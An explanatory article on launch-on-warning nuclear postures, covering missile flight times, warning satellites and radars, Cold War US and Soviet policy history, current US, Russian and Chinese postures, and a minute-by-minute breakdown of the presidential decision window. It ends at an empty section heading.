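# Launch on warning, short decision times and the pressure to automate nuclear launch decisions

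## Missile warning, launch timing and degrees of automation

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has detonated. The United States and Russia both keep their land-based missiles ready enough to do this. They developed the option during the Cold War because they feared a first strike would destroy the missiles in their silos, but it leaves leaders little time to decide. A missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. This decision window is the time left after subtracting what detection, assessment, communication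 and launch require. Some analysts doubt that people can judge a warning so quickly, or expect faster weapons to shorten the window further, which raises the question of how much of the decision to automate.

### The flight of a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025) divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn and leave a bright exhaust plume. This lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, depending on the design. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute timeline by a former missile launch officer, gives four to seven minutes for Russian missiles. The midcourse phase starts when the last engine stops.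 The warheads, the spent final stage and any decoys then drift through space together, for some 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States. Re-entry, or the terminal phase, begins at an altitude of about 100 km, where air resistance starts to slow the warhead, and lasts less than a minute.

Flight time depends on distance. An ICBM needs around 40 minutes to travel the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. A submarine can launch from much closer. For short ranges, ignoring the atmosphere and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the path that needs the least launch speed flies for √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity. From a submarine 2,000 km offshore, that is about 640 seconds, or just under eleven minutes, and a flatter path takes less time. Because flight time grows with the square root of range, launching from a quarter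 of the distance only halves it.

Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Once the boost phase ends, it has no engine that could turn it round. Test missiles carry a charge that a safety officer can set off by radio to destroy them in flight, but deployed American missiles do not. A bomber crew, by contrast, can turn back. Officials saw early that this mattered. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) include a planning study from around 1960 whose drafters doubted that US doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system.

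The pressure to fire early comes from missiles in silos. Silos are fixed and visible in satellite photographs, so an attacker can assign warheads to them years in advance. A submarine at sea moves and hides, so an attacker has to find it first. In Blair's timeline of a US response to a Russian attack, American ICBMs leave their silos 22 to 27 minutes after the Russian launch, just before the first Russian warheads land at 27 to 30 minutes. American submarines begin firing at 35 to 40 minutes, after the warheads have landed, and lose little by waiting. Several proposals for easing the pressure therefore focus on the silos. One is de-alerting, which means making reversible physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon.

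### What satellites and radars detect

One of the two main kinds of sensor the United States uses to watch for missiles is the infrared satellite, which can detect the heat of large rocket engines anywhere on Earth. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes detection as almost instantaneous; Blair puts it at one minute after launch. Because the satellites detect the engine, their evidence covers the first few minutes of flight and shows where the missiles were launched, how many there were and which way they headed. Once the engine stops, a warhead coasting through space is too faint for a sensor built to detect engine plumes.

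Ground radars detect missiles in midcourse. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's position and speed, which a computer can use to estimate where it will land. Five American early-warning radars are in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. They have a range of about 3,000 miles, but a missile that has just left a silo in Russia is still below their horizon. Knight-Boyle puts the first radar detection of an ICBM at about ten minutes after launch, and Blair at ten to fifteen.

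Both kinds of sensor are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends an order. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The satellite data go first to the Pentagon's command centre, to US Strategic Command in Omaha, which would direct a nuclear strike, and to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. Officers at these centres judge how confident they are that the attack is real before anyone alerts the president.

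Missile-warning operators want infrared and radar sensors to agree, a rule known as dual phenomenology. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual on missile warning that Hayes's institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The manual lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise that operators must distinguish from a real launch. Solar glare may fool an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo that follows a ballistic path. As a hypothetical example, suppose each kind of sensor produces a false report in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours on average.

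Two satellites that view the same missile plume from different angles can locate it more accurately than one, but they rely on the same physics, so both can be wrong in the same way. Radar and satellite reports also come together later in the warning system. A U.S. Senate report on two false alerts in June 1980 describes how sensors feed computer centres and communication links, where a fault can produce a false indication of an attack that no sensor has reported.

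Better engineering cannot bring the error rate to zero. According to the manual, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated"; operators can only reduce it by making the system less able to detect real launches. They set the balance differently for different users. Commanders within range of shorter-range missiles accept more false reports to get faster warnings, because they use them mainly to get troops under cover. The manual leaves "little room for error" in warnings of an attack on North America, even though the same satellites supply much of the data.

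If the satellites report an attack one minute into a thirty-minute flight and the radars report at ten to fifteen minutes, a president who waits for the radars has used up between a third and a half of the flight time. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure may decide to launch before the ground systems have reported. A state with poor satellite coverage must rely on radar alone. Postol (2022), a physicist who has long criticised the gaps in Russia's warning satellites, estimates that Russian leaders would get seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an attack from submarines, a quarter to a third of the warning time American leaders can expect.

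### Firing before, during or after the attack

A state that fires before the first enemy missile leaves the ground is preempting. It acts on strategic warning, which is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as forces dispersing or crews going on alert. These signs may never appear, and analysts may misread them if they do. Usage of the term also varies. The manual that Hayes studied defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", received anything from minutes to days or longer beforehand, while most writers on nuclear strategy have the longer periods in mind.

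Launch on warning means launching after the enemy has launched but before the first detonation. The decision is based on tactical warning, which is sensor data showing that an attack is under way. In Blair's Russian scenario, the first detonation comes 27 to 30 minutes after the enemy's launch, and the order to launch the silo missiles must go out well before then to save them.

Ride-out begins after the first detonation, when the state absorbs the attack and retaliates with whatever survives. By then there is little doubt that the attack is real, and satellites that detect nuclear explosions can help to confirm it. The danger is instead that too few weapons remain or that no one is left who can order their use. The size of that danger depends on the forces a state has built. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden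 and colleagues (2019) point out that the more survivable the forces, the less a president loses by riding out even a large attack. They still advise keeping the ability to launch promptly, because they think it complicates an adversary's planning and so helps to deter an attack.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on when the president launches. A president who preempts on bad intelligence, or launches on a false alarm, starts a nuclear war that might never have happened. If the president instead waits to ride out an attack, a false alarm passes without a launch, and waiting does harm only if the attack is real.

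US documents often use "launch under attack" instead of "launch on warning". During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. Others distinguish between them. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for a delayed launch by commanders who had to wait for confirmation that the attack was real. The archive's own commentary on a 1958 memorandum applies the phrase to a case in which bombs are already falling on British and American soil, which the Joint Chiefs' definition would exclude. More recent writers mostly follow the official sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) uses it for a response made before most of the forces, their command system and even the president are destroyed, and War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* uses it as the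 name of current US policy.

### Five degrees of automation

Critics have sometimes used "launch on warning" in a different sense. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, a Cold War article in a magazine by politically active scientists, described it as a system that would leave the decision to fire entirely to machines. In the official sense, the phrase specifies when the missiles leave, not who or what decides to launch them. A president who studies a satellite report for six minutes and then orders a strike has launched on warning, even if computers only processed the data. It therefore helps to grade automation separately, by how much of the chain from sensor to order machines handle.

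| Step | What the machine does | Nuclear example | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Picks an event out of background noise | Satellite data processing flags a rocket plume | No launch |
| Assessing | Works out what the event means | Computers predict impact areas from radar tracks | No launch |
| Recommending | Tells a person that the attack is real, or which response to order | A display rates the attack as genuine and puts one strike option at the top | No launch |
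| Ordering unless vetoed | Issues the order after a set delay | Software starts a countdown that the president can stop | Launch |
| Ordering alone | Issues the order when preset conditions hold | Missiles fire once sensors register an attack | Launch |

Detection and assessment have relied on computers for decades, though with people involved at many points. In the American network that warns regional commands of missile attack, the manual required operators in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report went out. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one action. The human check may therefore weaken when a false report would do the most harm, even if the degree of automation stays the same on paper.

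When a system only recommends a launch, a person still decides whether to order it. How well this guards against a mistaken launch depends on whether that person can still disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. A leader with a few minutes and no independent source of information has little to check the recommendation against.

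The largest jump in the table is from a system that recommends a launch to one that orders it unless vetoed. If the president is asleep, on a broken line or unable to decide, only the second system goes ahead with the launch. The Science for the People article says that the version most often under discussion would have given the president or a stand-in only a "yes-no" choice. Whether such a system recommends or orders depends on what it does when it gets no answer.

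Automated launch is the last step, in which the system itself issues the order. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet system often nicknamed "Dead Hand", although most accounts include a duty crew in the chain. A state may also automate one task heavily and another hardly at all. Chambers and colleagues divide a nuclear decision into assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the forces. A machine that transmits the president's order to the launch crews within seconds automates part of directing the forces, but the president still decides whether to launch.

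Pre-delegation, a different response to some of the same fears, gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, for instance when the president is dead or out of reach. They can still doubt a report, ask for another or hold their fire, whereas a machine at the last step does whatever its conditions specify. Authority to launch is distinct from the technical means to do so. Knight-Boyle describes an American command aircraft, the E-6B, that can fire Minuteman missiles if the control centres on the ground are out of action. The officers aboard still need an order from the president, unless a president has delegated that authority to them in advance.

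## How vulnerable missiles led both superpowers to plan launches on warning

The case for launching on warning starts with how few silo missiles might survive an attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 silo missiles and an enemy aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its silo, allowing for missiles that fail in flight and warheads that land too far away. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the country waits until after the attack to respond, it has about 90 missiles left. If it launches them all before the warheads arrive, the attacker has used 2,000 warheads on empty silos.

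The expected number of survivors is N(1 − p)ⁿ, where N is the number of silos, n the number of warheads aimed at each and p the chance that one warhead destroys its silo. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the survivors out of 1,000 silos show:

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 250 | 90 | 10 |
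| 3 | 3,000 | 125 | 27 | 1 |

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which favours the attacker. If one guidance fault made both warheads miss the same silo, the second would add nothing, and if all failures were like this, 300 missiles would survive rather than 90. The explosion of the first warhead can also destroy the second as it arrives, which planners call fratricide. No state has fired such a salvo, and an attacker would have to get the timing right on the first attempt.

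The attacker uses 2,000 missiles to destroy 910 if each of its missiles carries one warhead, but only 200 if each carries ten. This is why American officials worried around 1970 that the Soviet Union would put multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, on its large SS-9 missile.

If the same country also has 1,000 warheads on submarines, it has 1,090 left after riding out the attack and 2,000 if it launches the silo missiles in time (counting one warhead per silo missile). Launching on warning multiplies what the silo force can deliver by eleven, but it less than doubles the total retaliation. The value of the extra 910 warheads depends on their targets. The submarines can already destroy the enemy's cities. In the 1970s silo missiles were more accurate than submarine missiles, so planners wanted them for hardened military targets. The most important of those were enemy silos, but many would already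 be empty after the enemy's attack, which makes the extra warheads less useful in an actual war. The stronger argument for launching on warning is that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos may not attack at all.

### The American path to the 1979 option

In the 1950s American war planners gave priority to what they called "time urgent" targets, mainly the bases and command centres from which the Soviet Union could mount a nuclear attack. The first unified nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which President Eisenhower approved in autumn 1960, included options for both preemptive and retaliatory strikes on these targets. Preemption depended on strategic warning, which might never come, and military planners disliked the idea of absorbing a Soviet first strike. Launching on tactical warning was a middle option between striking first and retaliating only after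 being hit.

The idea had reached Eisenhower by 3 June 1959, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's science advisory committee, told him that sensors that could detect Soviet missiles in their launch phase would give the United States time to fire its own "before they are destroyed". Wiesner had little faith in anti-missile defences. He and his colleagues doubted that MIDAS, a planned infrared warning satellite, would overcome its technical problems, and they were more interested in putting the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

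Other officials objected within a year. In June 1960 Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, read a briefing by NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, on a proposed missile force for the alliance. Norstad wanted missiles that could survive an attack and be ready to react two to five minutes after warning. Smith found these demands inconsistent, since a force that can survive has little need to react instantly. A month later the National Security Council's Planning Board completed the study in which it questioned launching "irrecallable" missiles on warning alone. Its members expected a new radar network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, to give fifteen minutes' notice at best. They preferred to rely on a "bomb alarm" that reported actual detonations. The archive's 2001 edition describes this position as tacit support for launching only after confirmed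 nuclear explosions.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, was inconsistent about launch on warning. In November 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch every bomber on alert, along with all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the Atlas Ds. The archive's editor doubts this, because crews could not launch an Atlas quickly unless it was already fuelled and on alert. Yet when General Bernard Schriever argued that MIDAS would make launch on warning possible, McNamara reportedly became furious. A witness recalled him replying that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. A force that large could retaliate after an attack, since 2,000 warheads of the kind described above would destroy about 1,400 silos and leave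 8,600 missiles. In August 1962 McNamara rejected the air force's plan to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

Two months later the air force began to deploy Minuteman, a missile suited to the posture he had rejected. The first American ICBMs burned liquid fuel and took up to fifteen minutes to launch, whereas Minuteman burned solid fuel and needed no fuelling beforehand. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the air force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, told Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen in Montana could launch in thirty seconds once on normal alert, but that special safety conditions meant a launch would take hours for the time being. According to the archive, Zuckert was wrong about the delay, and crews could have launched the missiles immediately.

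Fast launch was as important to the targeting plans as it was to protecting the missiles. The air force assigned Minuteman to some 600 time-urgent targets and allowed 1.67 missiles for each, because some would fail. That comes to about 1,000 missiles, the number at which McNamara capped the force, although Zuckert asked for 1,200. Preemption was losing its appeal. In September 1963 Kennedy saw a study that estimated 30 million American casualties from the Soviet response to a preemptive attack. He concluded that preemption was "not possible for us", but planners kept the option in the SIOP.

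By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, had a new reason to want a fast launch. They feared a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the American missiles in their silos. They called a "fire on warning" doctrine the "best military answer" but thought it "politically unacceptable". The archive suggests this was probably because the doctrine would weaken the president's control. The planners expected the objections to fade as sensors improved and procedures became faster. Crews would also need new safety rules and shorter checklists.

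The air force deployed the sensors in the early 1970s as the Defense Support Program, the successor to MIDAS. Its satellites gave about twice as much warning of a Soviet ICBM attack as the radars. Officials still disowned launch on warning in public. In 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said he hoped no administration or Congress would ever adopt it. But Blair, the former launch officer, remembers practising it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974. The air force later proposed to demonstrate it by firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite report, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

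President Carter's Pentagon examined launch on warning in its 1977–78 review of nuclear forces. By June 1978 its analysts had apparently concluded that the capability was operational and might deter an attack by making the outcome uncertain. They did not think it could replace a less vulnerable missile. The president and every possible successor would have to know the warning system thoroughly, and if communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass within minutes to a survivor who had received the same briefing. The analysts accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

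Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, approved work on the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. A separate targeting review had recommended using only ICBMs, against a broad set of military and command targets, with as few civilian deaths as possible. Brown directed planners to have this version ready in 1981 or 1982 and to leave it out of the SIOP until it fitted with the other options. A Minuteman-only launch-under-attack option nevertheless entered the SIOP on 1 October 1979, with Soviet silos among its main targets. Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not meet the plan's objectives. In the 1980s planners therefore added the least vulnerable forces, bombers and submarine missiles, to an option that supporters had justified by the vulnerability of silos.

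### The dispute over deterrence and accidents

Brown had argued for the ability to launch on warning in 1970, when he was a member of the US delegation to the arms-control talks with Moscow. He told Henry Kissinger that if the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, a Soviet attack on the silos would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Brown wanted the capability without a doctrine that committed a president to use it. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, also saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence.

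Kissinger used a similar argument at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. He thought Soviet leaders would find it very hard to carry out a disarming strike, because the United States could respond with submarines and bombers and could also launch its Minuteman missiles on warning. The Minutemen alone, he thought, would cause 80 million Soviet casualties. He and the Pentagon's leaders wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States had a policy of launching on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was no disadvantage to "appear irrational" on the matter.

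The possibility of a timely American launch can make a Soviet attack much less attractive, even if no American president has promised to launch. In the silo example, if Soviet planners put the chance of such a launch at q, they must expect 90 + 910q missiles to escape. At even odds that is 545, about six times as many as under ride-out.

The critics thought this underrated the danger on the American side. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and one of the most hawkish, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis. He saw three responses to vulnerable silos: build a first-strike force, adopt launch on warning or move the missiles to sea. He conceded that the threat to Minuteman might force the United States to adopt launch on warning. Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms control agency, told Kissinger at the 1975 meeting that the posture was "accident prone". Another official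 worried that it would push one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis.

William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, objected to the option soon after it entered the war plan. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. The missiles would fly at "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets", and could provoke a major response for little gain. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed. Brown believed that Minutemen launched on warning could hit other military targets, which partly answered the complaint about empty silos. The targeting review had also recommended such targets, but the 1979 option did not follow it. Odom asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Brown withdraw the option, but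 according to the archive, the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

The two camps disagreed about how much the capability reduced the yearly chance of a deliberate Soviet attack and how much it raised the yearly chance of a mistaken American launch. If the two wars would be about equally bad, the capability is worth having only when the reduction is larger than the increase. Nobody could measure either, but surviving submarines make the reduction smaller because they already give an attacker strong reason to hold back. Analysts at the RAND Corporation came close to this view in 1975. They recommended developing the technical means for their deterrent value, advised against announcing the policy, and denied that the survival of the ICBMs mattered enough to justify a commitment to launch.

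President Reagan took a similar position in his 1981 directive NSDD-13. He told the armed forces not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Bombers, which could turn back, were to take off on warning. The archive notes that the directive still left room for the launch-under-attack option in the SIOP, even though a Pentagon study that year had concluded that the command system was unlikely to execute it. Supporters of this ambiguity tended to overlook that it requires keeping missiles on alert and training crews to fire them quickly, which also makes a mistaken launch possible.

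### What Soviet planners intended

American officials heard Soviet hints of the same posture. At a conference in 1969, Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Moscow institute on American affairs, told Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff that neither side needed to worry about its silos. He said either side would "simply empty out its silos" at once if warned of an attack. Sonnenfeldt asked whether that was existing doctrine.

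The subject came up again in April 1970 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first US-Soviet negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear forces. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let governments fire their missiles before the enemy's missiles hit. Some weeks later Gerard Smith, by then head of the American delegation, asked whether anyone should launch on "the possibly fallible reading of signals". General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, resented the question. He told an American general that a military man should know the answer, and later suggested that US military manuals assumed launch on warning. Smith thought Soviet doubts about American intentions might have some deterrent value, but he considered the danger of Moscow misjudging those intentions greater. He cited Laird's statement to reassure the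 Soviet side.

None of this shows that Soviet war plans called for launching on warning. Arbatov was an academic, and Semenov was speaking in a negotiation where a threat to launch early might have been useful. American intelligence later obtained stronger evidence that the Soviet Union could launch quickly. A report to Carter estimated that as many as 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes, even at a normal level of readiness. Launching on warning requires missiles that can be launched quickly, but a state may want them for other reasons, such as firing whatever survives the first explosions before more warheads arrive.

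Blair concluded that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the country's sensors improved, and remained so in Russia. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, disagrees. In *Does Russia Have a Launch-on-Warning Posture? The Soviet Union Didn't*, a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), he relies on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of strike:

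| Russian term | When the missiles leave | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Before any enemy warhead lands | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first warheads explode, while others are still on their way | No exact equivalent |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Ride-out |

Western writers often translate *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning, which Podvig considers a mistake. By Khromov's account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, and its leaders could order the intermediate strike only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the minutes before that, a "preliminary command" would raise the forces' readiness and permit a launch if further conditions were met, including confirmed detonations. If this is right, a false alarm from a satellite could not by itself have caused a Soviet launch.

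According to Podvig's history, Soviet leaders chose ride-out as their main posture during a bitter internal dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It gave them more time to decide and demanded less of the forces than launching between the first explosions and the last. That intermediate option followed in the early 1980s. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 missile (NATO's SS-18 Mod 5), from its electronics to its outer casing, so that it could fly through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions. According to Khromov, the programme cost about as much as hardening the silos had a decade earlier.

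This spending is good evidence for Podvig's case. A state confident of launching before the first detonation would have less reason to pay for missiles that could fly through a mushroom cloud, although hardening would also help against a pindown attack. He adds that the Soviet Union lacked dependable confirmation from two kinds of sensor, and so designed its command system on the assumption that leaders might not decide before the first warheads landed. But the evidence for the rule about waiting for explosions comes largely from one well-placed official, and the National Security Archive warns that Soviet nuclear strategy is "largely undocumented". High readiness does not settle whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning either, since Podvig himself describes thousands of Soviet warheads on alert and ready for use at short notice in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear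 weapons incidents* (2025).

### Present postures

According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the country retains the ability to launch nuclear weapons during an attack but "does not depend on" doing so for a credible response. The president's guidance instructs the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack, but it also keeps the ICBMs, the main source of that pressure, on day-to-day alert. US policy is to maintain a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, identify the report as a public summary of classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued that April.

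That guidance may change. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the Trump administration was reviewing it and would not conduct a new nuclear posture review. Colby was more worried about a regional war escalating than about a surprise mass attack, and expected very little time for decisions in such a crisis. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), he also insisted on "secure second-strike forces", which make an early launch less necessary. Earlier presidents have found the alert posture hard to change. George W. Bush criticised it as a candidate and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but both left office with the missiles still ready for a quick launch.

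Russia's position is less clear. A Carnegie Endowment commentary noted in 2015 that neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had ever explicitly said it would favour retaliation after an attack, as American officials usually have. Russia's published deterrence policy, as revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This permits a launch on warning but does not require one. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin described a response to incoming missiles that the National Security Archive takes as a strong sign of a launch-on-warning posture. Podvig agrees that it sounded like one but discounts the remark, because geography still gives Russian leaders too little time, however good their sensors are. He says of Russia's actual posture that "we don't really know".

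Other signs suggest that Russian thinking has not been confined to retaliation. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop their nuclear forces' related exercises, which implies that such exercises take place. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes a 2010 debate in which senior figures, including the security council secretary, Nikolai Patrushev, favoured preemption as a counter to fast American conventional weapons. A former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces was among those unconvinced.

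The Pentagon's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), reports that China is building its own launch-on-warning capability, which the report calls "early warning counterstrike". China probably made progress towards this in 2024 and will probably refine it for the rest of the decade. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the report. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike from silos would require. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos.

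China's motive resembles the American one of the 1960s. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, attributes the country's nuclear expansion above all to fear that American weapons could destroy its small force and that missile defences could stop any missiles that survived. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today, and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs. On the assumptions used for the 1,000-silo force, 640 attacking warheads would leave about 29 of those missiles if China did not launch before they arrived. Beijing repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first in its November 2025 white paper. Launching on an accurate warning would arguably keep that promise, since the enemy would already have fired, but launching on a false warning would break it.

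China's progress is uncertain. Korda (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the 100 loaded silos, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that only about 34 Chinese warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, with the rest in storage, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). If the Pentagon and the Stockholm institute are both right, most of the missiles in the new silos carry no warheads in peacetime, and China would have to install warheads during a crisis before it could launch those missiles on warning.

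## Where the minutes go between detection and launch

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, but a president who wants to launch the silo missiles first cannot spend half an hour deciding. Warning teams, communications staff and launch crews need most of that time. The decision window is what they leave over:

W = F − (d + a + b + s + l)

The minutes in the table come from Blair's 2019 timeline of a Russian attack, with his clock times grouped to fit the formula.

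| Term | What it covers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| F, flight time | From the enemy's launch until the first warhead lands | 27–30 |
| d, detection | From the enemy's launch until a sensor reports it | 1 |
| a, assessment | Warning teams judge whether the attack is real | 3 |
| b, reaching and briefing | Staff find the president, connect advisers, and explain the threat and the options | 6 |
| s, sending the order | Officers confirm the president's identity, then encode and transmit the order | 3 |
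| l, launching | Crews check the order and fire, and the last missile clears its silo | 7 |
| W, decision window | What remains for the president | 7–10 |

The five tasks add up to 20 minutes. If the first warheads land at minute 27, the president has seven minutes to decide, from minute 10 to minute 17. A full 30-minute flight would leave ten. These figures assume that everything works, and any delay reduces the president's time. If staff need eight minutes rather than five to get the president on the line, the president has only four minutes to decide.

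### The American sequence

Satellites report the launch within a minute. The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then have until minute four to state how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. They make this first judgement from infrared data alone, rating their confidence as none, medium or high. A medium rating is enough to trigger a call to the president.

Reaching the president takes up to five minutes, longer than any other step before the decision. By tradition, the Pentagon's command centre asks the defence secretary for approval to notify the president and open an emergency conference. If the secretary doesn't answer, the centre may go straight to the president or to a contact such as the national security adviser. Strategic Command shares this job and may reach the president first, possibly by ringing the president's mobile phone. Secure links are far less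 reliable when the president is travelling or on the way to a shelter, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018).

In a one-minute briefing, the head of Strategic Command describes the threat, sets out the possible responses and their consequences (mainly Russian civilian deaths) and recommends a response. One minute is about 150 words at a normal speaking pace. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019), by a former commander of NORAD, gives a longer list of what a president needs to hear, including the enemy's strategic intent, the fallout in neighbouring countries, the effect on allies and the likely reaction of the attacker's leaders. Winnefeld warns that the enemy's intent may become clear only gradually, if at all.

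The president then has from minute 10 to minute 17 to deliberate. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs or his deputy and ten other senior advisers and commanders should be on the line by now, but they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair reports that notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, both in exercises and in the several real emergency conferences set off by missile launches by North Korea and others in the decade before 2018. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

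The radars also report during these minutes. If they confirm the attack at minute 10, the president still has the full seven minutes to weigh a response, but if they confirm it at minute 15, two minutes remain.

Once the president has chosen a plan, the Pentagon's war room confirms the president's identity by asking for a code from a card the president carries. Its staff then write the launch order, which is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, the codes that unlock the weapons and a code that proves the order is genuine. They send it directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews, so no general further down the chain of command has to approve it. Strategic Command retransmits the order as a backup. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice order as a real one.

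The missile crews compare the code with one in their safes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal, all in about two minutes. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes.

In their study for Congress, Chambers and colleagues divide the same process into phases and give no minute-by-minute figures. They object to the common view that the process moves straight from warning to launch, and cite Blair's work as an example of that view. In their account, the president and advisers go back and forth between working out what is happening and weighing what to do, and a nuclear launch is only one possible outcome. They also write that a president can take as long as necessary.

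Both accounts can be true because they measure different things. Minute 17 in Blair's timeline is the deadline for saving the silo missiles. A president who lets it pass can still order a response from submarines, and from any bombers and silo missiles that survive. The formula measures how long one option stays open, but a president may easily mistake that deadline for the last chance to respond at all. Chambers and colleagues concede that the back-and-forth fits best when there is less pressure, and seven minutes leave time for perhaps one round of questions.

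The two accounts are harder to reconcile on when confirmation comes. Chambers and colleagues write that officers must have evidence from two kinds of sensor before they assess an attack as a viable threat, and that the president then considers a response. In Blair's timeline, Strategic Command briefs the president on options at minute nine, before the radars have reported. Officers may well brief early and expect confirmation to arrive while the president is thinking, but the president would then hear a recommendation to retaliate before the check meant to catch a false alarm.

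### Shorter flights

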